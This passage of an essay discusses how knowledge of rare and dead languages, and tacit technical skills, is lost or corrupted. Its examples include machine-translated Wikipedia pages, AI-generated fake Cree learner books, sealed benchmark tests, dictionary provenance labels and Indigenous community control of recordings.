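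The history of other countries' bomb programs is hard to interpret. Britain had sent scientists to Los Alamos during the war, yet its first test came nearly six years after it decided in 1947 to build a bomb. Much of that time went into producing plutonium. In *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, Dennis lists what a country needs, including nuclear material, money, specialists and institutions that can manage a huge project. A country that lacks several of these can fail for reasons unrelated to tacit knowledge. In *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, Ritchie (2023) treats the erosion of tacit knowledge as only one of several changes that would make disarmament hard to reverse.

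The United States did lose part of this knowledge. In the 2000s, it wanted to make more of a secret warhead material known as Fogbank, but it had kept few records and most of the people who had made it were gone. The new batches were faulty. Los Alamos's Nuclear Weapons Journal later explained that an impurity in the old ingredients had been essential, and that the original workers hadn't known this. Interviewing them before they retired would not have preserved this fact.

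Engineers recovered it because they could make the material again and test it. Skills that deal with nature can be relearned with effort, because nature still behaves the same way. Nobody can test a Manx sentence like this, because its correctness depends on convention. Once the last person who knew a convention has died, people can recover only what someone recorded.

### Machine translations that become training data

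Greenlandic and Inuktitut are related languages with tens of thousands of speakers, and people who knew them caught the errors described here. A language without speakers would have had far less protection against such errors.

Some people use machine translators to write Wikipedia articles in small languages they don't know. AI companies collect Wikipedia pages as training data. In a small language, these pages can make up a large share of all the text online, so the companies end up training the next translator on the last one's mistakes. People then use the new translator to write more articles. The journalist Jacob Judah described this loop in "How AI and Wikipedia have sent vulnerable languages into a doom spiral" (*MIT Technology Review*, September 2025).

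Kenneth Wehr, a German who had learned Greenlandic, took over the Greenlandic Wikipedia and deleted almost everything, because hardly any of its authors had known the language. He later asked Wikimedia to close the site, and its language committee agreed. Meta-Wiki's *Closure of Greenlandic Wikipedia* gives the reasons: only one or two Greenlanders had contributed in twenty years, most articles were very short or unintelligible, and machine translation had often produced nonsense. MIT Technology Review examined the Inuktitut edition and estimated that over two-thirds of the pages longer than a few sentences contained machine-translated passages.

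A few people can do this. Someone who pasted in ten 300-word articles every evening would add more than a million words in a year. That is more than the Bible contains, and the Bible is the largest single text in many small languages.

The reporting is good evidence that the pages existed and that companies train on Wikipedia, but weaker evidence of how much worse the pages made later machine translators. To measure that, researchers would have to train the same model with and without the pages and have speakers of the language compare the translations.

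### Fake books for learners

Books can do the same damage, and a learner is more likely to trust them. In 2024 a series of cheap guides to the most common words of various languages was on sale on Amazon. Antti Arppe, in *AI – Artificial Idiocy, not Intelligence*, went through sample pages for Plains Cree, an Indigenous language of Canada. Of the first eight verbs, he found one roughly right, two close in meaning and five entirely wrong. Here are some of the entries:

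| Cree word | Meaning in the book | Actual meaning |
|---|---|---|
| *itêw* | be | speaks to someone |
| *mîcisow* | get | has a meal |
| *niteh* | want | my heart |
| *amisk* | time | beaver |
| *êkwa* | thing | and |

The example sentences contained real Cree words but little Cree grammar. The sentence for "I have a man" began with a separate word for "I", where Cree would mark the person on the verb.

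Arppe suspected ChatGPT, so he asked it for common Cree words with example sentences and got similar nonsense. The similarity makes an AI origin likely but doesn't prove it. ChatGPT also translated *mīcisow* as "to eat" in a list of verbs and as "good" in a list of adjectives, a contradiction that someone who knew no Cree could have spotted.

Other people recognised the books by different signs. APTN News' *Amazon removes questionable Plains Cree language book after being contacted* reports that journalists got no useful information from the book's ISBN and found no trace of its author as a Cree teacher. The book is about Cree adjectives, but one reviewer pointed out that Cree doesn't really have adjectives. The language coordinator Laurie McLeod-Shabogesic found a similar book of Ojibwe verbs. She told Anishinabek News, in *Fraudulent Anishinaabemowin resources a serious concern*, that the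 supposed author's name and community change with the language. Academica's *How AI impacts Indigenous language learning resources, intellectual property* adds Inuktitut and Yurok to the affected languages.

Abenaki, an Indigenous language of Quebec and New England, is in a much weaker position than Cree. A count around 2010 found only 14 native speakers of its western form. Smithsonian magazine's *Can A.I. Help Revitalize Indigenous Languages?* cites a December 2024 Montreal Gazette report that books on Amazon contained wrong translations and even words that weren't Abenaki. Members of the Abenaki community recognised the problem, but few people are left who could check every page.

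Arppe noticed that the sellers also covered Norn, a Scandinavian language of Orkney and Shetland that died out in the nineteenth century. No Norn speakers are left to point out errors. But the surviving texts are little more than a ballad, a prayer and some fragments, so a long list of the most frequent Norn verbs would be suspicious even if no one had checked the entries.

These books were easy to expose because they were so bad. A current model could produce one with correct common words and a few plausible inventions, which would be harder to catch. The mistaken Manx rule for *quail* lasted for decades because it appeared in respectable books and most of what surrounded it was right.

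### Using up the past

Even a clean record can be useless for testing a model that has already read it. Chronologic could draw on a century of English books, but a language that survives in a few manuscripts has no comparable supply of text.

Holding back text for a test is a serious loss when little text survives. Suppose a language survives in 4,000 sentences and its scholars seal 400 of them at random. Learners and models lose a tenth of the record, and the test may still barely cover rare grammar. If a construction occurs five times in the whole record, there is a 59 per cent chance that none of those examples is sealed. The scholars could deliberately seal some of them, but learners would then have even fewer to learn from.

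They should also hold back whole documents, along with anything that quotes them. A Manx sermon may repeat a Bible verse word for word, so holding back the verse achieves nothing if the sermon stays in the training data.

Tests also become less reliable when developers use them repeatedly, even if nobody leaks a question. If a model's true accuracy is 80 per cent, chance typically moves its score on a 400-question test by about two points. Suppose a developer tries 20 versions of the model, all with this same true accuracy and with unrelated errors, and keeps the one with the best score. That score will be nearly 84 per cent on average.

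Where models exceed every expert, new outcomes keep providing fresh test material. For dead languages, the closest equivalent is material that nobody has read yet. An archive that finds an unknown manuscript or transcribes an old recording has one chance to use it this way, by keeping part of it offline and testing models on that part before putting it online.

### Recording what speakers reject

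Recordings seldom include what people would have refused to say, which is often what an evaluator needs to know. If a linguist had asked the last native speakers of Manx about *s'treisht lhiam* and written down the answer, Lewin would have had much less searching to do.

Doubts are also worth recording, because "I never heard that, but my grandmother might have said it" is different evidence from "nobody would say that". It is even more useful to record what the speaker would say instead of the rejected phrase. The linguist should also include some sentences known to be good and some known to be bad, to measure the speaker's tendency to say yes. Later users can then work out how far to trust that person's answers.

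Time spent on such questions leaves less time for conversation, which contains things no linguist would have thought to ask about. A reasonable compromise is to record a conversation first, then play it back and ask what else the speaker could have said. This is slow, and an elderly speaker may not want to spend their time on it.

Specialists who mark AI translations or medical advice today could also record their reasons and uncertainty before they discuss the case with each other. The scores for the Galen translations record only the markers' final consensus. Written reasons would help a successor, but experts can't write down what they don't know they are relying on, as the Fogbank case shows.

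### Dated archives and sealed tests

An archive unaltered since a known date can rule out later contamination, and libraries already hold a great deal of such material in print. For English, the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 is a sensible cut-off. That date is too late for Greenlandic, because experimental machine translators had reached its Wikipedia before the recent AI tools did. For evidence of traditional Manx, the cut-off must come before learners' writing became common, and even some earlier texts need care.

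A date shows only that a text existed by then, not that it is correct. Kneen's wrong rule dates from 1931, so filtering out AI text would not remove it. Catalogue dates can also be wrong, as the TypewriterLM paper reports.

Sealed tests need a custodian who neither builds models nor gains from a high score. The custodian can publish a cryptographic hash of the test, a short code computed from its text that would be different if anyone changed a single letter. This fixes the contents in advance without revealing them. Developers then receive only a score, and a limit on attempts slows how quickly they can learn about the test from repeated scoring.

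A model has to see the test questions to answer them, so if it runs on the developer's own computers, the developer can keep a copy of them. Running the model on the custodian's machines avoids this, but companies seldom hand over their best models. A simpler protection is to divide the test into parts and use a new one for each generation of models, though a small archive might have enough text for only two or three parts.

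### Labels for form and meaning

Dictionary editors could save later users much trouble by marking each entry as attested, reconstructed or invented. A single label isn't always enough, because an old word can have a new meaning. Some entries from Myaamia and Manx show the difference:

| Word | Form | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| *moohci*, "not" (Myaamia) | attested, exact sounds inferred | attested |
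| *treishteil*, "hope" (Manx) | attested | attested |
| *er-ash*, "back" (Manx) | attested | modern |
| *çhellveeish*, "television" (Manx) | invented | modern |

Each label should come with a source and a date so that readers can check it. The Myaamia database comes close by keeping the original spellings and translations beside the corrected ones. A teacher who needs a word for "television" can still use the invented one, and readers in fifty years will be able to see from its label that it was invented.

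The work takes specialists' time, and somebody has to update the labels when new evidence turns up. Labels are also easily lost. If a learner copies a word into a story and a company collects the story for training, the model receives the word without its label. Dictionary labels therefore give more protection to people and AI systems that consult the dictionary than to a model trained on ordinary text.

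A community's own database could serve such a system. CBC reported in 2026 that Sherbert, a language worker, is building one for his First Nation with an Indigenous-owned AI company. He expects far fewer invented words if the system works from verified knowledge. That is plausible, but he is describing his own project, so an independent test would be better evidence.

### Successors who can explain the work

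Archives can't replace people who know how to use them. Having some people practise a skill without AI may not be enough to preserve it. In the Polish study, doctors did almost half of their later examinations without AI, and their detection rate still fell. If AI caused the decline, regular unassisted work did not prevent it. Clinics might also need to test their doctors on recorded examinations with known adenomas to catch a decline early.

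Theoretical computer scientists are trying something similar with authors' understanding of their own papers. STOC, a leading conference in the field, now requires a video in which an author explains each submitted paper. The programme committee's reason, given in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026), is that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Authors and reviewers may still use AI. The conference also publishes the submissions with their authors' names and allows each author at most five.

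A video is harder to fake than a paper because someone has to vouch for the argument in public. But an author can read out an explanation that a model wrote, and viewers can't question a recording. A video also doesn't show whether the proof is right. A live conversation would test understanding better but take far more work. The public list for 2027 had 1,665 submissions in November 2026, about twice as many as in each of the two previous years. At ten minutes each, the videos alone would take more than 270 hours to watch.

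The rules are experimental, so there is no evidence yet that they preserve expertise. But they give authors a reason to understand their own results, which matters most for young researchers, who will be the judges of the 2050s. Lance Fortnow's *How Will We Judge?* (2026) describes a similar proposal for hiring from a group of theory faculty, who want committees to look at no more than three of a candidate's recent works and test how well the candidate understands them.

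### Who controls the recordings

Many people whose languages need preserving have good reasons to distrust those who offer to do it. In 1890 the anthropologist Jesse Walter Fewkes recorded stories and songs of the Passamaquoddy, an Indigenous people of Maine and New Brunswick. Some were sacred and not meant for outsiders. Smithsonian magazine reports that the Passamaquoddy had no access to the recordings for nearly a century. In late 2024 the Standing Rock Sioux Tribe became involved in a lawsuit with an educational company that it accused of keeping and profiting from its elders' recordings, and then asking the tribe to pay for access.

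Some restrictions concern timing and consent rather than money. Jared Coleman, a computer scientist whose tribal language is Owens Valley Paiute, says that people should tell certain stories only in winter, a rule that is hard to follow on a public website. Jacqueline Brixey and Danielle Boyer, who build language tools for Choctaw and Anishinaabemowin, let speakers withdraw their recordings at any time. A developer can delete a recording on request, but removing its influence from a trained model is much harder. Developers therefore need to ask speakers before training begins.

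These claims can conflict with the case for open records. Searchable texts let Manx speakers find mistakes that had survived for decades, and a closed archive makes such corrections difficult. A community could let people search for a phrase and see a few lines around it without letting anyone download the whole collection. It can also work with outside researchers on terms it has agreed to, as the Abenaki nation does with the Université de Sherbrooke. *Contribuer à la valorisation de la documentation des langues autochtones au Québec* (Charland, Godbout and Lemieux, 2024) describes that project.

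Community control is an advantage for sealed tests because recordings that a community has never released are unlikely to be in any model's training data. Its members may also be the only people able to write the answer key. They could test a company's system on the recordings without handing them over, and charge for the work. They may also decide that the recordings are for their grandchildren and that no machine should process them, and developers would then have to go without the test.
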